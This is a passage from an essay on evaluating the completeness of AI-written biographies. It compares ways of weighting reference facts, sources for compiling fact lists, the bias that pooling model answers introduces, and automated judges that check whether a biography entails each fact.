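Voorhees's pilot had a similar result. Two assessors made separate lists for each question, and their lists ranked the eight systems in the same order, except for two with nearly equal scores. An evaluator can usually trust one person's list to compare systems over many biographies, but it is less reliable for judging a single biography.

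To remedy this, Lin and Demner-Fushman let the assessors vote. Each nugget's weight is the number of assessors who called it vital, divided by the highest such number for that question. Recall is the total weight of the nuggets in the answer divided by the total weight of all nuggets. Rankings based on ten people's votes agreed better with each individual's ranking, with an average τ of 0.93 to 0.94, and far fewer questions had a median of zero. Most of the gain in agreement came from the second assessor, and adding more brought no statistically significant improvement.

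The average of ten assessors' opinions might not match what any real reader wants. In *Different Structures for Evaluating Answers to Complex Questions*, Dang and Lin (2007) tried other ways of combining the opinions and found that voting gave results close to those of methods that do represent a real user.

### Importance ratings from a language model

Paying several people to label every fact is expensive, and Jafari and colleagues have a language model rate the facts instead. The model gives each reference fact two ratings from 1 to 5. Relevance (r) is how directly the fact helps answer the question, and salience (s) is how central it is to the topic. In the instructions, a salience of 1 means a trivial detail and a 5 means that leaving the fact out "would seriously harm the answer". The two ratings are rescaled to run from 0 to 1 and added:

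Importance weight: w = α(r − 1)/4 + β(s − 1)/4

α and β determine how much each rating counts. (This β is unrelated to the one in the TREC formula.) Weighted recall is the total weight of the reference facts the biography covers, divided by the total weight of all reference facts.

Take an invented example of a former mayor, with α = β = 1 and ratings that a model might plausibly give:

| Reference fact | Relevance | Salience | Weight |
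|---|---|---|---|
| Mayor from 2008 to 2016 | 5 | 5 | 2.00 |
| Built the city's tram network | 5 | 4 | 1.75 |
| Fraud charge in 2017 | 5 | 4 | 1.75 |
| Acquittal in 2018 | 4 | 3 | 1.25 |
| Prize from a gardening club | 2 | 1 | 0.25 |

The weights add up to 7. A biography that mentions her time as mayor, the trams and the prize covers 4 of the 7, so its weighted recall is 0.57. With the acquittal instead of the prize, it would score 5/7, or 0.71. Ordinary recall would be 3/5 either way, so the weights work as intended here by giving a higher score to the biography with the more important fact.

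However, they don't address misleading omissions. The last column of the next table combines the charge and the acquittal into a single fact, that a court acquitted her of fraud, which has a weight of 1.75.

| Facts in the biography | Recall | Weighted recall | Weighted recall, one court fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mayor, trams | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.65 |
| Mayor, trams, charge | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.65 |
| Mayor, charge, acquittal | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
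| Mayor, trams, charge, acquittal | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

With the original list, adding the charge without the acquittal raises weighted recall from 0.54 to 0.79, and the misleading biography scores higher than the one that reports the outcome but leaves out the trams. With the combined fact, mentioning only the charge adds nothing to recall, while mentioning the acquittal conveys both, since an acquittal implies a charge. But the misleading biography still scores no worse than one that leaves out the court case, so an evaluator who thinks it is worse has to penalise it separately, for instance by counting a charge without its outcome as an error.

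Jafari and colleagues used the weights to rank the reference facts, then measured recall on the top fact, the top five and the full list. They found that models covered the few most important facts relatively well and the full list less reliably. If this holds up, low recall on a long list exaggerates how much a reader misses. However, a language model rated the facts and other language models wrote the biographies. They have probably all learned from similar texts, so the others are likely to mention facts that one rates as central. The difference might be smaller with human ratings.

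Jafari and colleagues also compared the combined weight with rankings by relevance alone and by salience alone. They recommend the combination partly because it gave the most robust recall across models and datasets. That is a weak reason, since the facts that models cover well aren't necessarily the ones readers need.

For biographies, the relevance rating probably adds little. Nearly any fact about a person helps to answer "Tell me a bio of" that person, so most facts should get a high rating. The formula also treats the ratings as evenly spaced. A fact rated 5 on both scales has a weight of 2 and a fact rated 3 on both has a weight of 1, so two "useful but not central" facts count as much as one essential fact, which an evaluator may not agree with.

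In a long list, minor facts can together outweigh the essential ones. Three essential facts with a weight of 2 each add up to 6, while 40 minor facts rated 2 on both counts, with a weight of 0.5 each, add up to 20. The essential facts would then determine less than a quarter of the score.

### Scoring only the vital facts

One way to keep minor facts from dominating a score is to ignore them. *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* does this with measures called VITAL. A language model labels each claim in a text as vital, okay or less important, whether or not it is true, and labels each reference fact as vital or okay. VITAL precision is the share of vital claims that a source supports, and VITAL recall is the share of vital reference facts that the text contains. Two further measures flag a text if any vital claim is unsupported or any vital fact is missing.

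To test the measures, the researchers took answers by GPT-4o to 6,733 questions and had the model make two altered versions of each. In one it removed the most important piece of information, and in the other it falsified it. The open-ended questions included 500 requests for biographies. The results for open-ended questions, in percent, were:

| | Original | Key information removed | Key information falsified |
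|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 83.6 | 83.6 | 78.8 |
| Recall, all facts | 24.4 | 18.6 | 23.2 |
| VITAL recall | 40.9 | 29.9 | 37.9 |
| Texts missing a vital fact | 87.2 | 91.2 | 88.6 |

FActScore didn't change when the key information was removed, as expected of a measure of precision. VITAL recall fell by 11 points, nearly twice as much as recall over all the facts. In relative terms the two falls are much closer, at 27% and 24%. The edits also removed more than intended. The original answers averaged 29 claims and the edited ones 20, so part of the fall in recall reflects shorter texts.

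The flag for missing vital facts is not very useful here because it marked 87% of the original answers. Open-ended questions had about ten vital facts each, and hardly any answer included them all. The flag works better for questions with a single answer, such as the number of planets in the solar system. These had about three vital facts each, and the share of flagged texts rose from 54% to 68% when the model removed the key information.

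The study acknowledges that nobody has established whether a person's occupation, birthplace or accomplishments matter most in a biography. A model asked to label these facts tends to call many of them vital, so the label distinguishes little. The study also leaves open how to set numerical weights. It tried weights that decline steadily down the ranking, but that assumes each fact is strictly more important than the next, which is rarely true.

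### Counting how many models mention a fact

To weight facts, Ning, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *MAD-Fact*, have several strong language models answer the same question, split the answers into atomic claims and merge claims with the same meaning. A claim's weight rises with the number of answers that mention it, and no person or model is asked how important it is. The idea comes from the same method for evaluating summaries that Lin and Demner-Fushman adapted for TREC, but Lin and Demner-Fushman counted the people who judged a fact to be vital.

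Their weighted recall divides the weight of the true claims in a text by the total weight of the merged list. It then divides that ratio by a number γ, which is at most 1, and caps the final score at 1. Setting γ below 1 accounts for the merged list containing more than a good answer needs.

The main objection is that models agree on famous facts, which are not always the important ones. Language models learn from overlapping collections of text, so a fact that thousands of web pages repeat will turn up in most of their answers. Suppose five models write about the former mayor. All five mention her office and the fraud charge, two mention the trams and one mentions the acquittal. If each fact is weighted by the number of models that mention it, the weights total 13. A biography that includes the office, the trams and the charge but not the acquittal scores 12/13, or 0.92, which would get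 full marks with γ = 0.9.

Agreement among several models is also weaker evidence than agreement among several people, because the models may share the same mistakes. Ning and colleagues treat the merged list as exhaustive and don't describe checking its claims against a source. If all the models make the same false claim, it gets the highest weight, and an accurate biography can't earn that part of the score. The method also can't reward a fact that none of the reference models mentioned, even if it is the most important one. These problems are worst for little-known people, because models make the most mistakes about them and probably agree on little beyond their nationality and profession.

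Ning and colleagues report a correlation of 0.70 between their weighted scores and human judgements, with a p-value of 0.036. These figures are consistent with nine data points, probably the nine models they tested. With so few, the true correlation could be anywhere from below 0.1 to above 0.9. Their questions covered general topics in English and Chinese, not biographies specifically.

Counting mentions can still be an easy way to collect candidate facts for a person to judge. Dietz, in *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, proposes that people decide which facts matter and language models do the repetitive work of matching them to texts. Dietz also warns that some common ways of involving experts anchor them, so that they end up approving what they are shown without scrutinising it. It is probably safer for assessors to write down the most important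 facts before they see any model's output.

### Facts that don't fit on a flat list

All these methods treat a biography as a collection of separate facts, each present or absent, which doesn't suit everything a biography contains. For example, a good short biography of an author with 20 novels should name some of them, but it may not need to name any particular one. A biography that names three will look very incomplete if the list of facts worth mentioning includes all 20 novels, and it will get no credit for those three if the list includes only three others.

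Chen, Feizollahi and colleagues (2026), in *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation*, address this with GAMUT, a test of completeness. An outline for each question describes what a complete answer contains, and fixed rules turn the outline into a list of checks for a judge model. The outline has five types of item. GAMUT's questions are about objects in photographs, such as plants, dishes and cars, but the types carry over easily to biographies:

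| Type of item | Possible use in a biography | Checks |
|---|---|---|
| Single fact | The person's profession | One |
| Strict list | The countries a president led into war | One per country |
| Flexible list | An author's novels | "At least N of these", with extra credit for more |
| Process | Mary I's removal from the succession, her return to it and her accession | One per step, and one for the order |
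| Relationship | A scientist's dispute with a rival | One for the rival, and one per aspect of the dispute |

Each item also belongs to one of three levels of importance. Checks on the most important level make up 60% of the score, those on the middle level 30%, and those on the background level 10%, however many checks each level has. Because these shares are fixed, 40 minor facts can't outweigh three essential ones, though they could in Jafari and colleagues' formula.

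A missing fact scores 0, a partly correct one 0.5, and a contradiction −2. A contradiction also counts as two checks in the denominator. If a biography passes four of the five checks on one level and omits the fifth fact, it scores 4/5, or 0.80. If it contradicts the fifth fact, it scores (4 − 2)/(4 + 2), or 0.33.

Chen and colleagues tested 14 models, and the best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 58.7%. The questions required identifying an object in a photograph, so the score doesn't show how complete the model's biographies would be.

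Even this format alone wouldn't catch the misleading biography of the mayor. If the outline listed the charge and the acquittal as two steps of a process, a biography with only the charge would still earn credit for the first step. Whoever writes the outline has to notice the problem and make the acquittal the fact to check for. They also have to choose the threshold for each flexible list, such as whether an author's biography should name three novels or five, which is much like choosing K.

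## Compiling the list of reference facts

After deciding what kinds of fact matter, an evaluator can collect the facts from an encyclopedia or other retrieved texts, a database, the answers of several language models, texts by human writers, or the subject of the biography. The choice of source can change recall far more than the choice of model. In one test, the same model covered 64% of the reference facts taken from other models' answers but only 16% of those taken from human answers, although the questions also differed.

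### Encyclopedia articles and retrieved passages

The simplest procedure is to take a person's Wikipedia article and have a language model split it into facts. This takes a few model calls per person, and every fact comes with a source. However, the list omits whatever the article's editors left out. Most language models were also trained on Wikipedia, so recall measured against an article probably overstates recall against a fuller record.

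Jafari and colleagues used a variant of this procedure for the 183 people in the FActScore set. They retrieved Wikipedia passages for each prompt and had a language model extract short facts from each passage separately. They then merged the results, grouped similar facts into clusters and kept one fact per cluster. The lists averaged 11.4 facts. The results, apart from the ratio in the second column, are in percent:

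| Model | Claims per reference fact | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 3.1 | 14.1 | 10.9 | 9.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 3.3 | 14.0 | 9.9 | 8.3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2.5 | 13.3 | 9.1 | 8.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 2.5 | 9.9 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.2 | 8.0 | 5.0 | 4.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 2.8 | 6.3 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

A rough estimate from multiplying the averages is that a typical Gemini biography made about 35 claims, five of which the evidence supported, and covered just over one of the 11.4 reference facts.

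One likely reason for the low precision is thin evidence. Jafari and colleagues checked each claim against the retrieved passages, not against the whole of Wikipedia. If the passages held only the 11.4 listed facts, and each fact could support one claim, then even a flawless biography with 35 claims would have a precision of about a third. This is only an estimate, and the same reasoning fails on LongFact, the set of general knowledge questions. Gemini made 8.1 claims per reference fact there, which would cap its precision at 12%, yet its measured precision was 28.6%. The passages must therefore support more claims than the list has facts. (Anyone looking up the LongFact results should use the paper's table, where GPT-4o mini has an F1 of 36.8%. The text gives it 44.4%, which is actually Gemini's recall.)

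So thin evidence probably explains part of the low precision, but I wouldn't expect it to explain all of it.

The instructions for extracting facts are a more likely cause of the low recall than the shortness of the list, which should make it easier to cover. They tell the model to choose facts that offer "new insights or something unusual" and to avoid general statements. In the accompanying example, a passage about Adam Brody opens by calling him an American actor, but none of the four extracted facts includes that. One of the facts combines a Golden Globe nomination with the award category, the role and the series. A biography that mentions the nomination but not the role gets no credit, because the judge model has to be strict. The models also probably had little information about the more obscure people in the set.

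An evaluator can avoid the precision problem by using different evidence for the two measures. A short list of main facts is enough to measure recall, but measuring precision requires the widest evidence available.

### Knowledge graphs

A knowledge graph stores facts as triples, such as "Marie Curie, place of birth, Warsaw". Wikidata, from which Min and colleagues drew their list of people, is the best-known public one. A program can download a person's triples and turn each into a sentence with a template. This costs almost nothing, needs no language model and produces few duplicates.

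A knowledge graph only holds facts that fit a predefined relation. For Mary I, it can supply her dates, parents, husband and title, but not how she got back into the succession. It also holds many entries that don't belong in a biography, such as library catalogue numbers. A missing entry is ambiguous. If a woman's record lists no children, she may have had none, or nobody may have entered them.

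### Pooled model answers and human answers

In *VERIFACT*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built lists of reference facts from model answers for some questions and from human answers for others. They used VeriFact, their method for extracting and checking facts, on FactRBench, a set of 1,096 prompts that cover general questions, not biographies specifically.

Four models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.1 405B) answered 649 of the prompts, which came from real conversations with chatbots. VeriFact split the answers into facts, checked each one using Google Search, and kept those the evidence supported. This left about 71 facts per answer, so the four answers to a prompt could contribute up to 285. Liu and colleagues had already removed questions such as "What are the top-10 restaurants in Tokyo?", because nobody could list everything a complete answer should contain.

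Pooling requires a lot of checking. The four answers to a prompt contained about 346 claims to check, which meant collecting more than 7,000 web pages, some probably more than once. At that rate, compiling lists for 183 biographies would take over 63,000 checks.

The other 447 prompts came from Reddit forums about science, history, engineering and economics. Liu and colleagues chose questions posted after January 2024 to reduce the chance that the models had seen them in training. Each question had at least two answers with more than 35 upvotes and at least 70 words. Questions had 2.83 answers on average, with about 64 facts in each.

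The table shows six of the 12 models tested, with figures in percent. A star marks models whose answers went into the pool.

| Model | Precision, chatbot prompts | Recall, model answers | Precision, Reddit prompts | Recall, human answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.11 | 77.13* | 80.66 | 16.54 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 83.28 | 69.35* | 75.35 | 15.94 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 78.80 | 68.40* | 73.19 | 13.75 |
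| Mistral 123B | 85.24 | 67.28 | 77.88 | 16.57 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 84.97 | 64.12 | 78.02 | 16.29 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.40 | 58.00 | 69.72 | 14.42 |

Although Qwen2.5 72B supplied no answers to the pool, its recall was four times higher when measured against model answers than against human ones. The two results used different prompts and different sources for the list, so the effect of each change can't be separated exactly, but some of the figures help estimate it.

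Qwen's precision was only seven points lower on the Reddit prompts, so these questions were not much harder to answer accurately, but they may have been harder to answer completely. A question about the causes of a war can have several good answers that share few facts, so a model that gives one of them will miss most of the facts in the others.

The human lists also seem to include facts that VeriFact couldn't confirm. On average, the evidence supported 44 of about 64 claims per human answer, but the average length of the lists suggests that Liu and colleagues kept all 64. Even if Qwen covered none of the unconfirmed facts, its recall on the confirmed ones would be only about 24%, so unconfirmed facts explain less than a fifth of the gap.

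Liu and colleagues say recall is lower because human answers are much more diverse than model answers. This seems plausible, since a list from four models probably contains much of what a fifth would write. To test it, the same four models could answer the Reddit questions, and an evaluator could score Qwen's answers against lists drawn from the human answers and from the model answers. Recall near 60% against the model lists would mean that the source of the list causes most of the gap, while recall near 16% would mean that the questions do.

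Until someone does this, the overall recall that Liu and colleagues report is hard to interpret. GPT-4o's 52.42% is an average over both sets of prompts, and it would fall if FactRBench contained more Reddit questions.

### Why pooling favours the models in the pool

Suppose four models each state 20 true facts about a person. Ten of the facts are in all four answers, and the other ten in each answer appear only in that answer. A fifth model is just as good, stating the same ten shared facts and ten true facts of its own.

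| List | Recall of a model in the pool | Recall of the fifth model |
|---|---|---|
| All 80 entries, with duplicates | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| 50 different facts | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 40 different facts from three other models | 0.25 | 0.25 |

With duplicates removed, a model in the pool scores twice as high as an equally good model outside it, because its own ten facts are on the list. Keeping the duplicates makes this advantage look smaller but raises every model's recall, since each common fact counts four times. Liu and colleagues don't mention merging duplicates across answers, which may be another reason recall against their pool is so high.

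The example assumes that a model in the pool writes the same facts again when tested. In practice its answers vary, so the advantage is smaller. Liu and colleagues still warn that the starred results may be inflated. Llama 3.1 405B scored ten points higher than the smaller Llama model against the pool that included its own answers, but slightly lower against the human answers. This is consistent with an unfair advantage, although recall against the human answers varied so little between models that the ranking may be mostly noise.

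The last row of the table shows the remedy. The evaluator leaves out the answers of the model under test and scores each model against the pooled answers of three others. Leaving out closely related models, such as those in the same family, is also sensible.

Human texts, such as obituaries and entries in biographical dictionaries, can also supply facts that every model in the pool missed, which is the main reason to prefer them for biographies. Someone who knows the subject has already chosen what to include. But finding such texts takes time, many are under copyright, and each is written to suit its occasion. An obituary, for example, usually presents its subject favorably. Combining two or three texts of different kinds is safer than relying on one.

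### The subject's own account

Some facts about a person are in no public source, and only that person can supply them. *StorySage* (Talaei, Hippler and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that interviews people over several sessions and writes their autobiographies. One part asks questions while another records the memories that come up. Other parts plan the chapters, write them and prepare the next interview.

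When an AI system writes an autobiography from memories that a person shared, the list of reference facts is unusually clear. The autobiography should contain those memories, and an evaluator can count how many it includes. In a study with 28 participants, Talaei and colleagues found that StorySage produced more complete narratives than a simpler baseline.

Users can skip questions, propose topics and edit the drafts. This suits an autobiography, but it makes the record a poor standard for judging anyone else's biography of the same person. The former mayor from the earlier example would presumably mention her acquittal, which newspapers may have barely covered, but she might prefer not to discuss why she was on trial. Recall against her account measures only how much of what she said appears in the biography, and a claim can agree with her account and still be false.

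### Tests that supply the facts

Recall is also well defined when the evaluator gives the model a list of facts and asks for a biography that includes all of them. The list is then complete by construction, and the evaluator doesn't have to choose a target K.

*LongWeave* compiles reference facts about invented people, so no model can have learned anything about them in training. A script creates a central character, then adds relatives, colleagues, employers, works and events as a knowledge graph. It gives the model the triples from the part of the graph nearest to the character. Templates turn the same triples into the target sentences for the judge. Each model wrote 800 biographies, with target lengths from about 1,000 to 8,000 tokens and more triples for the longer ones.

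Even with every fact in the prompt, the best model, o3-mini, covered only 89.30% of the target sentences, and GPT-4o covered 82.72%. Newer models may do better.

LongWeave's scores don't measure precision. Its description mentions penalties for fabricated information, but the judge's instructions only cover whether each fact is present. Some of the facts are also much less interesting than others. In one example, the subject is an ambassador whose manifesto appeared in 1874, and the triples include the job and social class of a Barry Ballard, born in 1979. Leaving out Ballard's social class lowers a biography's score as much as leaving out the manifesto.

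He, Yen and colleagues (2025), in *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation*, measured both sides. Their models had to include every claim in the prompt and add nothing else. They used the 183 people from the FActScore set, with an average of 50.5 input claims, and 111 famous people, with an average of 20.1. In a third test they gave models the claims about one famous person under another's name, for instance asking for a biography of Oscar Wilde as a pioneer of quantum mechanics. Figures are in percent:

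| Model | F1, FActScore set | Perfect biographies, FActScore set | F1, famous people | F1, swapped names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91.9 | 7.7 | 94.0 | 74.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89.1 | 2.2 | 93.4 | 45.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.8 | 6.6 | 93.1 | 1.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.4 | 0.6 | 83.5 | 23.7 |

Only 14 of GPT-4o's 183 biographies contained all the input claims and nothing else, even though its F1 looks high. Claude scored 1.0 with swapped names because it refused to write something false, which many people would prefer. Precision in this test means agreement with the input, so a biography that calls Wilde a physicist can have perfect precision.

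Jafari and colleagues also tested Llama 3.1 8B with the same 183 names, and its F1 was 4.0%. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the lists differ and the low precision in that test was partly due to limited evidence. Still, they show how much easier the task becomes when the model doesn't have to recall anything. Running both kinds of test on the same people can help an evaluator explain omissions, because a model that leaves out a fact given in the prompt isn't doing so for lack of knowledge.

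A high score on a closed list doesn't guarantee a readable biography. He et al. pasted the input claims together unchanged, which gives a perfect score by design. A judge model gave these texts an average of 2.01 out of 5 for following instructions across all the tasks in the study, compared with 3.75 for Llama 3.1 8B.

### Building and testing a list

For real people, the evaluator has to assemble the list. The evaluator first retrieves texts about the right person from at least two sources that didn't copy from each other, and saves copies so that later tests use the same evidence. Liu and colleagues saved complete web pages. When they checked the same claims against the saved pages and against live Google searches, the share of claims supported was 10 to 16 percentage points lower with the saved pages, which is a reason to save a large collection.

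The next step is to extract facts that each make sense without the surrounding text. "She was the youngest member" is useless on a list without the name of the group. Liu and colleagues examined 451 facts that an earlier method had extracted from model answers and found that 12.7% were incomplete, about half of them because a condition was missing. When annotators filled in missing details in a larger sample, the checker changed its verdict on a quarter of the corrected facts, often from supported to contradicted. Liu and colleagues consider biographies easier than most texts in this respect, because their sentences depend less on one another. Splitting combined facts, like the one about Brody's nomination, also helps because a biography can then earn credit for part of one.

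A program that removes duplicates by grouping similar facts may merge distinct ones, such as "Marie Curie won a Nobel Prize in 1903" and "Marie Curie won a Nobel Prize in 1911," which differ only in the year. A person should check the merged groups for at least a sample of the biographies.

The evaluator then filters the list. He et al. require a list to be non-empty, free of duplicates and contradictions, and sufficient for the task, which is a good minimum for other lists too. If two sources give different birth years, the evaluator can accept either or drop the fact. The evaluator should also remove facts already in the prompt, private details, and facts about other people. The remaining minor facts can stay with low importance weights. It's best to write down the filtering rules before reading any of the biographies under test, since it is tempting to drop a fact that a favourite model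 missed.

The evaluator should also date the list, since some of its facts will stop being true. One FactRBench question asks why English is not the official language of the United States. Llama 3.1 70B answered that the country has no official language, and its answer had a precision of 100%. In March 2025, President Trump signed an order making English the official language, so the same answer would now be wrong. Putting the list's date in the prompt, for example "as of 1 January 2026", makes clear which version of the facts the model should give.

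Finally, the evaluator should test how recall changes when another source is added. If the old list has N facts and a biography's recall is R, and the new source adds n facts of which the biography covers a share r, then:

New recall: R′ = (N × R + n × r) / (N + n)

Recall rises if the biography covers a larger share of the new facts than of the old ones, and falls otherwise.

For the scientist with 20 reference facts, biography A covers five and biography B covers ten. Suppose an obituary contains 12 facts about her, seven already on the list and five new. A covers none of the new facts, while B covers four, which had counted as unlisted details. A's recall falls from 0.25 to 0.20, and B's rises from 0.50 to 0.56. B still ranks higher, but the first list understated the gap between them. If another source changed the scores this much again, the list would still be too short.

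The overlap between sources also gives a rough idea of how many facts are still missing. Biologists estimate the size of an animal population by marking the animals they catch, releasing them, and counting how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. The same method estimates the total number of facts as the number in the first source times the number in the second, divided by the number they share. For the scientist this gives 20 × 12 / 7, or about 34 facts, of which the combined list has 25. The true total is probably higher, because obituary writers consult encyclopedias and every source mentions the main facts, so the overlap is larger than it would be by chance.

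### People with thin or biased records

In May 2018 a Wikipedia editor rejected a draft article about the physicist Donna Strickland because its references didn't show that she was notable enough. She won a Nobel Prize that October. An evaluator compiling a list from Wikipedia in the summer of 2018 would have found no article about her, though she had been publishing for more than thirty years. Newspapers have similar gaps. The *New York Times* didn't publish an obituary of the journalist Ida B. Wells, who died in 1931, until 2018.

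For someone like Strickland before the prize, the facts exist but are scattered over university pages, conference programmes and journals. Searching these takes longer, and for many biography subjects it also means reading sources in another language. Pooling model answers is a poor substitute, since models make the most mistakes about little-known people.

A record can also be long but lopsided. If nearly everything in print about a man concerns one lawsuit, most of the facts on his list will too, and a biography that covers his career will have low recall. If articles about women mention marriages and children more often than articles about men do, the lists will too, and a model that writes about everyone's work in the same way will have lower recall for women. One precaution is to sort everyone's facts under the same headings, such as education, work, honours and family, and look for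 headings that are empty or overfull in one group of people. An empty heading is a reason to search further before concluding that there was nothing to find.

Some people will still have short lists, so a single fact covered or missed by chance can noticeably change the average recall. Suppose a model covers nine of ten facts about the little-known athlete and 24 of 60 about the head of state. The average of the two recall scores is 0.65, but dividing all the covered facts by all the listed ones gives 33/70, or 0.47. One fact about the athlete counts as much as six about the head of state in the average, while the combined figure depends mostly on the head of state. It is better to report recall separately for people with short and long lists.

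When the reference list has only three or four facts about a person, recall for that person means very little, and it may be reasonable to leave them out. The evaluator should then report how many people were left out and who they were, because these exclusions can turn a sample chosen to include obscure people into one made up mainly of celebrities.

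## Checking whether the biography contains each fact

A human or machine judge takes each fact on the reference list as true and decides whether the biography states or entails it. A text entails a fact if the text couldn't be true without the fact also being true. Checking precision reverses the test, so the source has to entail the biography's claim.

### Borderline cases

Suppose the list gives the former mayor's date of birth as 3 March 1954. A biography that says she was "born in the 1950s" is accurate but doesn't cover this fact, because it doesn't entail the date. If the list says only that she was born in the 1950s, a biography with the full date does cover it. An evaluator who thinks the decade is enough should put the decade on the list rather than tell the judge to be lenient about dates, which would also let through vague dates for her election and her acquittal.

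Two sentences can cover a fact that neither covers alone. If one sentence of a biography says that a woman joined the transport department in 1990 and the next says that she became its head six years later, together they entail that she became head in 1996. A judge that sees one sentence at a time would miss such facts. *LongRecall* (Ardestani, Kamalloo and Rafiei, 2025) counts a reference fact as covered if any combination of the answer's statements entails it.

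A job title covers any fact that follows from its meaning. For example, calling someone a former senator entails that she held political office. A professor of chemistry probably has a doctorate, but some don't, so that title doesn't cover the doctorate.

Suppose a biography names the right award but gives the wrong year. If the award and its year are listed as one reference fact, then under strict grading the biography doesn't cover it. If they are listed separately, the biography gets credit for the award only. The wrong year also lowers the biography's precision in both cases.

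People and models sometimes disagree about whether an answer contains a fact when it leaves out a detail. In one example from Ardestani and colleagues, an answer described where the town of Pittston lies but left out Luzerne County, which the reference fact named. In another, an answer described Finneas O'Connell's general role in Billie Eilish's music without saying that he produced the song "Bad Guy". The human judges accepted both answers and the models rejected both. The models were right under a strict definition of entailment, though many readers would agree with the human judges. It helps to write down a rule for missing details before judging begins.

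### Three automated methods

Dejl and colleagues built and compared three methods for automating the judgement. Each starts from a set of source texts instead of a finished list of facts, and returns a list of covered facts and a list of missing ones. The score is the factual recall calculated from these lists.

The most elaborate method checks for entailment between individual statements. A language model splits both the answer and the sources into atomic statements, replaces words like "he" with names, and breaks up statements that still combine several facts. It then rates each source statement's relevance to the question, and the method discards those below 3.5 out of 5. The model compares the remaining statements in pairs to find which entail others. The method merges statements that entail each other, and counts a source statement as covered if a chain of entailments leads to it from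 a statement in the answer.

For an answer with *a* claims and *c* source statements, this takes 2*ac* + *c*(*c* − 1) comparisons. Biography B's 30 claims and the scientist's 20 reference facts would require 1,580. An evaluator who has already removed duplicates from the list only needs to check whether each claim entails each fact, which takes 600 comparisons.

In another method, the model writes questions about the content of the biography and the sources, then removes duplicates and irrelevant questions. It answers each remaining question separately from each text, drops answers that the text supports only weakly, and compares the remaining answers to each question. For example, if a source's answer to "When did she become mayor?" is 2008 and the biography gives no answer, the biography is missing that fact.

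The simplest method is to give a model the question, the sources and the answer in a single request and ask it to list what the answer covers and leaves out.

To test the methods, Dejl and colleagues needed answers whose completeness they already knew. They took 1,200 samples from WikiContradict, a collection of contradictory passages from Wikipedia. People had labelled each answer by whether it used both passages, which should score 1, only one, which should score between 0 and 1, or neither, which should score 0. They also took 500 samples from ConflictBank, where one artificial text supports a true fact and three support a false alternative. A statement of the true fact should score 1 against the text that supports it and 0 against the others.

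Dejl and colleagues ran each method with five language models. The entailment method did worst with every model on both datasets. Averaged over the datasets, the best version of the single request matched the expected result 85% of the time, and the best version of the question method 81%. A manual check of 50 WikiContradict samples showed a wider gap:

| Method | Outputs without any error | Most common errors |
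|---|---|---|
| Entailment between statements | 48% | Covered facts marked as missing or the reverse |
| Questions and answers | 66% | Missed facts and duplicates |
| Single request | 88% | The same wrong verdicts and missed facts, but fewer |

The single request probably did well because the model could read every statement in context. The entailment method compares statements in isolation, which makes them easy to misread, and an error at any step carries over into the next.

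The single request is simpler, but its results depended much more on the choice of model, with a standard deviation of 0.044 between models compared with 0.009 for the question method. On ConflictBank, the question method was significantly better with three of the five models. Dejl and colleagues examined some of the single request's failures there and found that it sometimes failed to match equivalent statements in long texts because the wording differed. The single request also returns only two lists, without showing which statement in the answer covers which fact.

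These tests provide little evidence of how accurate recall scores are when they fall between 0 and 1, as nearly all scores for biographies do. For example, an answer that uses one of two WikiContradict passages passes whether it scores 0.1 or 0.5.

### LongRecall

LongRecall, developed by Ardestani and colleagues, narrows down the possible matches before asking a language model about them. It first splits the answer into self-contained statements at the same level of detail as the reference facts. For each fact, it picks out the statements with the most similar wording and asks the model whether any of them, alone or together, entail the fact. If they don't, it searches again by meaning, which can match "car" with "automobile", and asks the model about the new candidates. A fact that fails both rounds counts as missing.

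Ardestani and colleagues compared LongRecall with word matching alone and with a single request to Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small model from 2024. QAMPARI and RoMQA contain questions whose answers are lists, while ExpertQA's answers are paragraphs. The table gives F1 scores for the judgements themselves. Here precision is the share of accepted matches that were correct, and recall is the share of correct matches that the method accepted.

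| Method | QAMPARI | RoMQA | ExpertQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching words | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.01 |
| Single request, Gemini | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.42 |
| LongRecall, Gemini | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| LongRecall, Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.55 |

Matching words works for lists of names but fails almost completely on paragraphs, because an answer can express the same fact in different words. Biographies are most similar to ExpertQA, where LongRecall had its smallest lead over the single request.

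Another language model, Llama 3.3 70B, produced the labels used to determine which matches were correct. Ardestani and colleagues chose it after labelling 80 pairs from each of two datasets themselves. Its agreement with their majority verdict was 0.87 on QAMPARI and 0.82 on ExpertQA, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. That is good agreement, but some of the differences in the table could still reflect how closely each method's judgments resemble Llama's.

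The single request came last on both list datasets here, although it was the best method in Dejl and colleagues' manual check. This is partly because Gemini often matched a reference fact with itself, instead of with something in the answer, when both were in the same prompt. RoMQA questions also have 108 correct answers on average, far more than the few facts in a WikiContradict sample, and Dejl and colleagues used larger and newer models.

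For a biography with a list of 20 facts, a sensible compromise is to give the judge the whole biography and one fact per request. The judge can then combine sentences and work out who "she" refers to, without having to keep track of a long list. This takes 3,660 requests for 183 people. In Dietz's scheme, the model records the supporting evidence with each verdict. If the evidence is an exact quotation, a program can check that it occurs in the biography, which would catch cases where the judge matched a fact with itself instead of with text in the biography.

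### Facts the biography doesn't mention

Some evaluations check whether the biography is consistent with each fact, rather than whether it contains each fact. A biography that never mentions the mayor's acquittal doesn't contradict it, so it could pass a consistency check.

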